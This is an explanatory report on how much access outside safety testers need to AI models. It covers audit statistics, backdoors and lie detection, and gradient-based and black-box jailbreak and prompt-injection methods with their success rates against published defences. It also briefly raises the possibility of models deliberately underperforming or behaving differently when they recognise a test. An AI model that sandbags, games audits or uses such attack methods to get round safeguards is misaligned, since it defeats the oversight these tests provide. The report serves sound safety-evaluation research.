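# White-box and black-box access for outside safety testing of AI models

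## What do black-box, grey-box and white-box access let an outsider do?

Many companies that build large AI models now let outsiders help test them for dangerous abilities and faults. How much the outsiders can find out depends partly on the access the company gives them. With black-box access, they can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, they can also inspect and change the model's internals. Grey-box access covers various arrangements between the two. Researchers and companies disagree about how much access a serious safety test requires, and the answer depends a lot on what the tester wants to know.

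Companies that synthesise DNA to order screen those orders for hazardous sequences. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight AI models would help someone get round this screening by designing fragments that look unrelated to the target sequence but still reassemble into it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused every time, although the researchers had worded the prompt to hide its purpose.

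The refusals don't show whether those three models can do the task. It is plausible that they can't, since human experts with up to five hours each averaged only 0.22 out of 1. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored perfectly on a related task, designing ordinary fragments for assembly, so it is also plausible that they can. Liu and colleagues report that every agent they tested beat the median expert on all three of their tasks, which can only be true of the agents that answered. Whether a model is unable or only refusing matters because people keep finding ways round refusals, and these don't help them if the model lacks the ability.

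### From prompt to output

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes those numbers through many layers of arithmetic. This arithmetic uses learned numbers called weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next. The weights and the architecture (the plan of which number multiplies which) determine what the model computes. The intermediate values, called activations, vary with the input. At the end, the model has a raw score, called a logit, for each token that could come next. The softmax formula converts logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The logarithms of those probabilities are called log-probabilities. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again.

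A toy model has three weights. The prompt is the number 2, which the model multiplies by an input weight of 0.5 to get a single activation of 1. It multiplies that activation by an answer weight of 2 to get a logit of 2 for the right answer, and by a refusal weight of 5 to get a logit of 5 for "Sorry". The logit for the wrong answer is fixed at 0.

| Next token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
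|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 4.7% | −3.05 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0.6% | −5.05 |
| "Sorry" | 5 | 94.6% | −0.05 |

Now imagine a second toy that never learned the subject, so that its answer weight is 0. It gives "Sorry" a probability of 98.7%. If the software always picks the likeliest token, a user gets "Sorry" from both toys and cannot tell them apart. Someone who can read the log-probabilities can do so with one query. In the first toy the right answer is about 7.4 times as likely as the wrong one, and in the second the two are level. (Real dangerous tasks run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, so a glance at the log-probabilities settles much less there.)

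A gradient measures how a chosen score would change if the inputs or the weights changed slightly. In the first toy example, suppose the score is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of "Sorry", which is 2 − 5 = −3. Its gradient with respect to the input is −1.5, so a smaller input should raise the score. Lowering the input from 2 to 1 raises the score to −1.5 and reduces the share of refusals from 95% to 77%. A gradient-based attack uses the gradient in this way, so the attacker doesn't have to guess which direction to change the input.

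The gradient with respect to the refusal weight is −1, so lowering that weight also helps. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on new data, makes many small changes of this kind. When the refusal weight reaches 0, the two toy models behave differently. The first gives the right answer 79% of the time, while the one that never learned the subject gives each of the three tokens a probability of one third.

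### The levels of access

Most writers on the subject take their terms from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which borrowed some of them from software security. With black-box access, an outsider can design inputs, send them to the model and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as log-probabilities or some of the activations. With white-box access, the outsider has full access to the weights, activations and gradients, and can fine-tune the model.

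Casper and colleagues added two terms. An outsider with de facto white-box access can run arbitrary processes on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights. Outside-the-box access covers information beyond the model itself, such as training data, source code and the results of the company's internal tests. It isn't on the same scale as the others, since someone could read every training document without ever prompting the model.

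Their matching of techniques to levels comes down to this:

| Technique | What the outsider needs | Lowest level that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated search without gradients | Queries | Black-box |
| Attacks built on another model and tried on this one | Queries | Black-box |
| Attacks guided by token probabilities | Log-probabilities | Grey-box |
| Attacks guided by gradients | Gradients | De facto white-box |
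| Attacks on activations; study of internal mechanisms | Activations and weights, at least indirectly | De facto white-box |
| Fine-tuning | Further training | De facto white-box |
| Copying the weights | The weights themselves | White-box |
| Review of data, methods and source code | Company records | Outside-the-box |

The only row that requires full white-box access is copying the weights, which is not a testing technique. Under this scheme, an outsider can therefore use every testing technique that works on the model's internals without holding a copy of the weights. This is true only if "arbitrary processes" is taken literally. A real interface supports some operations and not others, and Casper and colleagues describe designing a sufficiently flexible and secure one as an open problem.

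Other papers define these categories differently. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, and reserves white-box for evaluators who can also specify the loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists custom fine-tuning under outside-the-box access. Grey-box seems the most natural label for a limited fine-tuning service, which gives evaluators some control over the model but hardly any view of its internals. Because usage varies, readers learn little from the statement that an evaluator "had grey-box access" unless it comes with a list of the permitted operations.

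### Holding, running and modifying

"Access to the weights" can mean three different things: holding a copy of them, running computations on them, and changing them.

An outsider who holds the toy's weights has the numbers 0.5, 2 and 5 on their own computer. They can run any test at any time, unobserved, and repeat it next year on the same model. Evaluators who work through a company's interface often can't do this. Brundage and colleagues list very low rate limits, unannounced switches to weaker models under heavy load, and updates during an evaluation that invalidate earlier results. A copy therefore gives outsiders independence and repeatability more than new techniques. It also carries the largest risk, because it can leak and the developer cannot take it back.

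An outsider can run computations on a model without having a copy of it. The outsider sends the prompt 2 to the developer's machine, asks for the activation and gets back 1, or asks for the gradient with respect to the input and gets back −1.5. Steering, which means changing the activations during a run to change the model's behaviour, also needs no copy, since it leaves the weights unchanged. These results can still reveal the weights, because anyone who knows that the input was 2 and the activation 1 can work out that the input weight is 0.5. Real models are far harder to reconstruct, but Casper and colleagues warn that some products of weights and activations could let an outsider recover the weights, while handing over a small subset of the weights themselves would probably do little harm. Charnock and colleagues point out that even log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size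 and architecture.

Permission to modify a model is separate from permission to inspect its internals. OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 let customers upload training data and query the altered model without receiving the weights. Conversely, a company could return activations on request but allow no changes. The two permissions carry different risks, since a person who can fine-tune a model may be able to train away its refusals without understanding its internals.

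People who argue about whether auditors should "get the weights" can easily talk past one another, because the phrase can mean holding the weights, running them or modifying them. The fear of theft is about holding them. Auditors need to run the weights to obtain gradients and activations, and to modify them to search for suppressed abilities through further training.

### The model and the product around it

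The public uses a product built around a model. The developer typically adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with the user's text), filters that check inputs and outputs, and monitoring for abuse. A refusal can therefore come from the model's weights, as a result of post-training, or from a separate classifier behind the API, the interface through which programs query a model. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*.

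*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested the model using only Anthropic's ordinary API. Claude Fable 5 refused 222 of the 1,273 questions in MedQA, a set written in the style of medical licensing exams. It scored 96.6% on the questions it answered, but 79.7% with refusals counted as errors, which is below two older Claude models and GPT-5. On RareBench, a test of rare-disease diagnosis, it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. Each of these refusals came back as empty text with a code marking it as a refusal, which looks more like a block at the API than the model declining in its own words.

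The 96.6% calls for some caution because the refusals were not a random sample. Basic-science questions made up 92.3% of them, compared with 45.1% of the questions answered. Still, all three comparison models got most of the missed questions right, so difficulty alone is a poor explanation for the misses. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents handle concealed biological threats, reports a problem similar to the one in *ABC-Bench*. Providers' filters stopped so many requests that only a fraction of runs reached the agents.

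The direct remedy is to test a different version of the model. A helpful-only model lacks the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and an evaluator can query it like any other. If Anthropic and OpenAI supplied helpful-only versions of the three models that refused the DNA task, with the filters off, black-box queries would largely show whether the models can do it, unless they deliberately underperformed. The evaluator would need the companies' cooperation but no access to the internals. Charnock and colleagues class helpful-only models under black-box access, and Brundage and colleagues class them under outside-the-box access. These labels fit badly because they describe how deeply an outsider can examine a model, not which version the outsider gets to test. A version may also differ from its description. Bowen and colleagues note that Meta ran cybersecurity tests on models it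 described as having no guardrails, but those models still refused requests.

Testing with deep access to the model can still leave out parts of the product. A copy of the weights doesn't include the filters or the staff who ban abusive accounts. To find out whether a company notices someone splitting a harmful project across several accounts, a tester has to look like an ordinary customer. Brundage and colleagues observe that special treatment would spoil this kind of assessment.

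### The outsiders and their questions

Some outsiders work by arrangement with developers. METR tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, Apollo Research looks mainly for deception, and SecureBio, where most of the *ABC-Bench* team works, covers biological risk. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Academics often work with whatever the public can use, as Okonkwo's team did. Independent security researchers look for ways around the safeguards, sometimes breaching the terms of use, so many want legal protection for good-faith work.

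Outside testers vary, and so do their questions. Some ask about capability, meaning what the model could help somebody do. Others ask about robustness to misuse, meaning whether a determined person can get that help out of the product as sold. A third question is whether the model has hidden goals. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, separates this question from capability, since a model can obediently help a criminal, or break rules while trying to be useful, without being both dangerous and misaligned. A tester with a helpful-only model can make good progress on capability and still know very little about the model's goals.

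Outsiders also check developers' claims, and sometimes an API is enough. According to Anthropic's documentation, blocked Fable 5 queries pass to Claude Opus 4.8, but all 1,945 refusals that Okonkwo and colleagues logged carried Fable 5's identifier. This may mean only that the fallback doesn't operate on the interface they used. Checking other claims requires documents. According to Brundage and colleagues, METR has read the unredacted version of a company's safety analysis and could then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable, which access to activations and gradients would not have helped it judge.

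## Why is black-box access said to be insufficient for a rigorous audit?

Casper and colleagues argued that an auditor who can only query a model cannot audit it rigorously. When they wrote in early 2024, every publicly known outside audit of a leading model had been black-box, and they worried that regulators would adopt this as the standard. Google had told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues also thought a weak audit could be worse than none, because it can lead people to trust a system that nobody has examined properly.

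### The argument

Set out as numbered premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. A language model accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Their guesses tend to miss jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), inputs that someone has optimised to cause errors, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off.
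2. Someone who can only query the whole system can't test its components separately. If a harmful request fails, the auditor may not know whether the model or a filter stopped it.
3. The results depend on which queries the auditor chooses. A developer who knows the queries can also make the model behave well on them and leave the underlying flaw alone.
4. Black-box explanations are unreliable. Auditors can change parts of an input and watch the output, but this often misidentifies the cause of a decision. A language model's own account of its reasoning also tends not to match how it reached the answer.
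5. A failure found by querying says little about its cause. The developer's main remedy is then to train the model on the bad examples, which may not fix the underlying problem.

Only the premises about coverage and the choice of queries describe problems that could result in an auditor passing a dangerous model. Explanations and causes matter a lot to someone who has to repair a model or who is contesting a model's decision about them, but an auditor who only has to report whether a model gives useful help with nerve agents can do that without knowing why it does. Giving auditors a version with the filters off would largely remove the difficulty with components, and that would still be black-box access.

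### How much 10,000 clean answers can show

Suppose a model fails on an unknown fraction *p* of queries, and an auditor draws *n* queries independently from the traffic that real users will send. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

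The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. Medical researchers use the same result when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact formula, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the approximation, known as the rule of three.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that deployed language models process billions of queries a day, so a service with a billion queries a week is not an extreme case. For such a service the bound works out as follows:

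| Clean queries in the audit | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The right-hand column gives an upper bound, and the audit can't show whether the true number is close to that bound or zero. A model that fails once in a million queries would pass a 10,000-query audit 99% of the time, and would then fail about 1,000 times a week in use. To lower the bound to one failure a week, the auditor would need three billion queries without a failure, which is three weeks of the service's entire traffic. Whether this matters depends on the failure, since a company can tolerate 1,000 rude replies a week but probably not 1,000 sets of working instructions for a pathogen.

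All of this assumes that the auditor's queries are independent, that the auditor notices every failure, and that the queries resemble real use. Auditors often write a few prompts and reword them many times, so their queries aren't independent. With 100 prompts, 100 variants of each, and a correlation of 0.5 between variants of the same prompt, the standard correction divides 10,000 by 1 + 99 × 0.5. That leaves the equivalent of 198 independent queries and a bound of about 1.5%. Graders also miss failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that detecting no events doesn't show that a treatment is harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection was. If an automated grader overlooks half of a model's failures, the bound doubles.

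Test queries that don't resemble real use are a bigger problem. Suppose every test query is in English, while 2% of real traffic is in languages in which the model fails one time in ten. The real failure rate is then at least 0.2%, nearly seven times the 0.03% bound, yet the model could still pass all 10,000 test queries. Adding more English queries would only give a more precise estimate of the failure rate in English.

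The 3/*n* bound can be correct and still be useless when failures have rare triggers. If a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has a backdoor that opens when three particular tokens appear in a row, a random three-token string has one chance in 10^15 of opening it. The failure rate on ordinary traffic is close to zero, but anyone who knows the trigger can make the model fail every time. People who write jailbreaks also search for inputs that work, building on whatever nearly worked, rather than drawing queries at random. The bound therefore covers accidental failures but not deliberate attacks. Casper and colleagues say that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system "without additional assumptions", and I think that is right, since each of the failures above comes from an assumption that didn't hold.

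Jones and colleagues offer a partial solution to the problem of scale. A single answer shows only whether the model failed that time, so they estimate the probability that each test query produces the bad output, either by sampling many answers or, with less computation, from log-probabilities. They then measure how fast this probability rises among the worst queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 produces the bad output once in 10^8 attempts, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 10^4. An audit that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 such queries would almost certainly find no bad output. But the exponent has halved, and if it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, which is the kind of regularity they found, the worst query in 10,000 will produce the bad output 1% of the time and the worst in 100,000 will do so 10% of the time.

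Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. This is much better than the 3/*n* bound allows, but it relies on an assumption about the shape of the tail. Most of the experiments also used log-probabilities, which makes them grey-box. The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so it wouldn't help with the English-only audit or the backdoor.

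A model's behaviour can also change with the product around it. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that outside testing cannot cover every context in which a company might deploy a model, whereas examining the internals could reveal a harmful ability that none of the tested contexts brought out. This applies the coverage premise to contexts instead of prompts. They also claim, less convincingly, that black-box evaluation mostly amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe. A tester who sets a model a DNA-design task and scores the fragments is measuring what the model can do, without relying on its description of itself.

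### What "rigorous" has to mean

Casper and colleagues say in their paper's title that black-box access is insufficient, and they write in the text that white-box and thorough outside-the-box access are necessary for rigour. The two conclusions they state a few lines earlier are milder. They conclude that auditors should disclose the access and methods they used, and that deeper access allows "substantially more scrutiny" than queries alone.

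It is hard to dispute that white-box access lets an auditor do more than black-box access does. Someone who holds the weights can also send queries, and so can do everything to the model itself that a black-box auditor can. The stronger claim, that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, depends on a standard of rigour that queries can't meet, and the argument doesn't specify that standard.

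Whether black-box access is insufficient depends on what "rigorous" means. If a rigorous audit must guarantee that no input causes a failure, queries are insufficient, but no other current method can give that guarantee for a large language model either, so no audit of one would be rigorous. If a rigorous audit must use every existing technique, black-box audits fail by definition and the five premises are unnecessary. A more reasonable requirement is that an audit explain failures well enough to guide repairs. The premises about explanations and causes support the strong claim under that definition, though explaining failures this well is a larger task than deciding whether a model is safe to release.

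A rigorous audit is probably best defined as one that answers a stated question with a known risk of error. By that definition, black-box access is insufficient for some audits but not others. Queries are enough to find out whether a model scores two groups of job applicants differently on average, but they are almost certainly not enough to rule out a backdoor.

### The case for black-box access as the minimum

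Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, conclude instead that auditors need black-box access at the very least. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the architecture without its weights, and the finished model. Two models can share the same data or architecture and still behave differently, so evidence from those sources applies to a whole family of possible models. Querying the finished model, which they compare to crash-testing a car, gives evidence about the one the company will release.

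Black-box access also has practical advantages. The same test works on any model that takes the same kinds of input and gives the same kinds of output, so a regulator can standardise it and needn't redesign it when a developer changes the architecture. Auditors can test situations that haven't arisen yet, and the developer reveals few secrets. Querying the product also tests the behaviour that users encounter, including the effects of its filters. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that may not emerge in controlled tests.

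This is consistent with the claim that black-box access is insufficient, since it can be necessary without being enough. Cen and Alur themselves say that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it follows good practice, and that auditors sometimes need log-probabilities or other information. The disagreement is about where to start, and Cen and Alur would begin with queries and add access when the question requires it. They think full access to the training pipeline is often unnecessary, because an auditing procedure that works at scale can't be tailored to every system.

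One approach treats an audit as a hypothesis test to decide how much more access a question requires. If the auditor presumes that a model complies with a rule, a test that finds no violation only fails to refute the presumption without confirming it, and the developer does best by handing over as little evidence as possible. If the auditor presumes that the model doesn't comply, the developer has a reason to supply enough evidence to overturn the presumption.

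Queries alone can give a regulator a rigorous answer if the regulator sets a tolerable failure rate and the queries resemble real use. If the rule is that a model may fail on at most 0.1% of queries, a model exactly at that limit would get through 10,000 independent queries without a failure only about once in 22,000 attempts. A clean run is therefore strong evidence that the true rate is lower, though no number of clean queries could establish a rate of zero. Cen and Alur give the example of New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which requires auditors to compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. Cen and Alur see no clear need for anything beyond queries in that case, given a suitable set of test applicants.

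Cen and Alur overstate the case when they write that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. A developer could give auditors answers that didn't come from the model it sells, and a model might behave differently if it recognises that someone is testing it. They list manipulation among the open problems at the end of their paper.

### White-box methods can't prove the absence of a flaw either

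Casper and colleagues hope white-box methods can provide evidence that a failure doesn't exist, which is hard to do by querying the model. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' views. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal representations whether a user had said they were conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

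The reasoning is fine, but "no classifier" is hard to establish, because an auditor can only report that the classifiers they trained didn't work, and somebody else's might. And if the auditor's inputs don't include the trigger for a backdoor, the auditor may well see nothing unusual in the activations. Reading the weights would avoid this problem, but the thorough analyses Casper and colleagues cite cover networks that perform simple tasks, and they call scaling up such work an open challenge.

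*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) notes that Casper and colleagues gave no concrete technical method for a white-box audit, and proposes one for bias that works by steering a model's activations. This method often found substantial bias where an ordinary black-box test found little. To check that the bias was real, the researchers used a different black-box test, which supported the white-box result. A better set of black-box queries could therefore apparently have found the bias too.

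### Experiments that vary only the access

Such comparisons can't settle the dispute, because the method changes along with the access. A decisive experiment would keep the model, the flaw and the auditor's resources the same and vary only what the auditor can see.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) train a small neural network as the auditor for each task. They give it the audited model's outputs, then the logits or log-probabilities, then the activations of one hidden layer after another, starting nearest the output. They separately vary the number of queries and the size of the auditing network.

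On one task, the auditor estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. More access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was reasonably large. That makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

Another task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues score detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With outputs alone, the auditor scored about 0.5, however many queries it had. Access to the logit raised the average score by 0.08, the layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05, for a total of only about 0.7. This is good evidence that black-box access is insufficient for this particular task. It also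 undercuts the guarantee that Cen, who worked on both papers, had earlier offered with Alur.

The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, the auditor scored 0.90 on average. Adding the layer nearest the output raised this to 0.98, and deeper layers added almost nothing on three of the four models. But the auditor had trained on labelled lies of the same kind. When an auditor with full access and all the data was tested on other kinds of lie, its score fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

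These figures are for one type of auditor, and another method with the same access might do better. The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs each. The experiments tested access only up to activations, not gradients or fine-tuning.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, provide some evidence against the claim that black-box access is insufficient. They trained models to predict how stroke patients would fare, planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, and had GPT-6 Astra audit them through a tool that returned only predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also reported many false or exaggerated problems. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check, 60% failed a test they had fixed in advance, although most of these were real but small irregularities.

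Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two unflawed neural networks. Its descriptions of the networks accounted for 95.1% of the variation in their predictions, compared with 94.7% from queries alone. Liu and Yang didn't repeat this with flawed models, so the comparison doesn't show whether access to weights helps it find flaws. The coverage premise also applies only weakly here, because the models took only 25 inputs and the flaws were broad. Each under-predicted subgroup, for example, covered 6% to 13% of the patients in the training data.

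The argument that black-box access is insufficient is strongest for a large language model whose flaw appears only on rare inputs, and neither experiment tests that case. To test it, researchers could plant such flaws in copies of one model, include some clean copies to count false alarms, and randomly assign equally skilled auditors to different levels of access. Each group would get the same time and computing power and could use the best methods its access allowed. If the auditors who could only query the model found as many flaws as the others, with no more false alarms, the argument would be wrong for that kind of flaw. If they found far fewer, the researchers would still have to test access to activations, gradients and fine-tuning separately to learn which made the difference. Auditing games, in which teams look for a flaw that researchers have trained into a model, are the closest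 existing design.

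## Does finding inputs that make a model fail require gradients?

Testers don't need gradients to make a language model fail. In tests from 2025 and 2026, people and automated searches that didn't use gradients broke nearly every defence they tried. Gradients could still be worth having if they helped testers find failures more efficiently, or find failures that no other method finds. Casper and colleagues claim that they do both. The first claim holds for one kind of search but is doubtful for others, and there is little direct evidence for the second.

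### What a gradient adds to a search

Suppose a tester wants to know whether adding 20 tokens to a harmful request can stop a model from refusing it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about two million ways to change a single one of those 20. A black-box tester has to try them one at a time, and most attempts return the same refusal, so the tester can't tell which came closest. With log-probabilities, the tester could see whether a change made the refusal slightly less likely, but would still need a separate query for each change.

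With gradients, the tester can estimate the effect of all two million changes together. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, perhaps 4,096 of them. A backward pass works through the model's computation in reverse, at roughly the cost of two ordinary runs, and gives the slope of the score for every number at every position. The estimated effect of replacing one token is then

change in score ≈ *g* · (*new* − *old*)

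where *g* is the list of slopes at that position, *new* and *old* are the two tokens' lists of numbers, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. None of this arithmetic requires running the model again.

The estimate is rough because a slope describes the effect of a tiny change, and swapping one token for another is a large one. Suppose each token is a single number *x*, and the tester wants to lower a score equal to 10 − 2*x* + *x*². The current token is at 0, where the slope is −2, and the only other tokens are at 1.5 and 3.

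| Token | Estimated score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (current) | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 9.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 13 |

The token at 3 has the best estimate but the worst true score, so testers use the gradient only to draw up a shortlist, then run the model on candidates from it to get their true scores. Image models are easier to attack this way because a slightly altered pixel is still a valid pixel, so the tester can follow the gradient in small steps. Casper and colleagues note that white-box attacks dominate tests of image models, but concede that text is harder.

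In the example, the lowest possible score is 9, at *x* = 1, but no token is there. A tester who can change the activations instead of the text isn't restricted to real tokens and can move straight to 1. Casper and colleagues add that some failures may be easier to find in activation space, because the model represents concepts more abstractly in its inner layers, and that testing there takes less computation, because the gradient doesn't have to travel all the way back to the input. They cite several studies of image models in which resistance to changed activations was associated with resistance to changed inputs. Charnock and colleagues, citing a 2025 paper by Che and colleagues, say that access to internal states makes red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) more effective than queries alone. However, there may be no text that puts the model in the state the tester found.

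### Gradient-found strings in 2023

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known gradient method for text. It searched for a 20-token string that, added to a harmful request, made the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing to help. Each round used gradients to shortlist replacement tokens at every position, checked 512 of the replacements exactly and kept the best. To find strings that worked widely, the researchers ran the search on many requests and several models at once.

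Zou and colleagues tuned one string on 25 harmful requests, then tried it on 100 others. It succeeded on 98% of them with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, both open-weight models. An older gradient method, which tried replacements at only one preselected position each round, did as well on Vicuna but reached only 35% on Llama 2. The success rate can therefore depend as much on how the tester uses the gradient as on having it.

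The researchers also tested strings made on open models against closed models, whose gradients they couldn't get. They counted a request as answered if any of several strings worked. By that measure, they succeeded on 86.6% of 388 requests with GPT-3.5, 46.9% with GPT-4, 66.0% with Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% with Claude 2. They suggest that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Running the search for longer eventually made the strings work less well on other models, apparently because they became too specific to the models used to make them.

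An outsider can therefore use gradients against a model with only black-box access to it, provided another model's weights are public and the two models are similar enough. This has become much less effective against newer closed models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that strings from Zou and colleagues' method succeeded 15% of the time on GPT-4o and 2% on Claude Sonnet 4. A method that rewrites requests using a fixed template, without gradients, succeeded 97% and 24% of the time, respectively. Zou and colleagues' method may be weaker than other white-box methods, though, because the paper's later experiments use two others, chosen because they did well overall.

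### Comparisons on the same defences

The most ambitious test of defences so far is by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads so that the agent acts against its user. Most of the defences' developers had reported success rates for attackers close to zero. Nasr and colleagues got above 90% on most of them, using four kinds of attack:

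- gradient search of the kind Zou and colleagues introduced;
- reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to write better attacks by rewarding the ones that score well;
- an evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts in the light of how the target responded;
- a public competition with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes.

Nasr and colleagues tried gradients on only one of the 12 defences, so their results don't show that gradients generally do worse than other methods. For each defence they chose the attacks they expected to work, and they considered gradient methods too unreliable to recommend. The one defence they tested with gradients was RPO, which adds optimised protective text to the prompt. Gradient search succeeded against it 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%. The reinforcement learning wasn't purely black-box, because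 its reward depended partly on the probability the target model assigned to the harmful text. Nasr and colleagues would call this black-box access with logits, but this report calls it grey-box.

The comparison between the evolutionary search and people is more informative. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%, using up to 800 queries per scenario. This comparison favors people somewhat, since sometimes hundreds of them worked on a scenario that the search attempted once. Only three people tried all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two.

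Information about a defence also helped, even without access to any internals. One defence, MELON, runs an agent a second time with a different prompt and checks whether it takes the same actions. On a Llama model, the evolutionary search beat MELON 76% of the time with no information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with a full description. An auditor who has to choose might reasonably prefer a design document to gradients.

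Gradient search has improved since then. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave AI agents more than 30 existing attack methods and had them develop better ones, which the agents did mostly by recombining and tuning the existing methods. One target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection. The best older method succeeded 82% of the time after tuning, and the best new ones succeeded 100% of the time. Nasr and colleagues had reached 96% on that model with their evolutionary search, but on a different benchmark. Theirs was arguably harder because the attacks had to make an agent carry out actions, while the attacks in *Claudini* only had to make the model output one particular word.

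Average results for whole families of attacks are less reliable than these figures suggest. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares 16 black-box methods and four white-box ones under matched conditions. On the models whose internals were accessible, methods that rely on an assisting language model seemed to have an advantage, but leaving out a single method reversed it. The paper also found that an attack can score badly because the model didn't understand the rewritten request, which makes the model look safer than it is. On those same models, 20.3% of requests got a harmful answer in their original form but a harmless one after an attack rewrote them.

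### Are gradients cheaper?

A search that changes one token at a time almost certainly requires gradients. Zou and colleagues' search uses them to narrow its options, then checks 512 candidates in each of 500 rounds, for a total of 256,000 checks. Checking all two million single-token changes in every round would take a billion. Casper and colleagues point out that some black-box attacks use many queries to estimate a gradient that white-box access would supply directly, and it is hard to dispute that those attacks would need fewer queries with white-box access.

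The best black-box methods for language models rewrite whole passages instead of changing one token at a time. They do this with another language model that already encodes a lot about what persuades or confuses such systems. When Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-70B, it took a median of 37 queries. Across all the models and defences they tried it on, the medians ranged from 13 to 110.

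A rough calculation also gives no reason to think that gradients reduced the computation needed for the search. The *Claudini* tests allowed 10^18 arithmetic operations for each attack on the 70-billion-weight model. By a common rule of thumb, processing one token takes two operations per weight, so the budget would cover about seven million tokens. Thirty-seven queries would use that much only if each ran to about 190,000 tokens. The comparison leaves out the computation used by the language model that writes the attacks, and the gradient search may not have needed its whole budget.

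Human testers have to be recruited and paid, so a developer that wants to test every new version of a model each week can't easily repeat a competition. It can automate both gradient and black-box searches, so this is an argument for automation more than for gradients.

### Do gradients find failures that nothing else finds?

Casper and colleagues argue that gradient methods find a different kind of input from the attacks that people and language models write in ordinary language. Gradient methods tend to produce strings that look like gibberish, which nobody would think of and a random search would be very unlikely to find.

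Gibberish strings found with gradients may cause failures that other inputs also cause. If a model gives the same dangerous instructions in response to gibberish and to a well-told story, an auditor who found only the story would still correctly report that the model gives dangerous instructions. Finding the gibberish matters more to the developer, who might otherwise train the model to resist stories and leave it vulnerable to gibberish.

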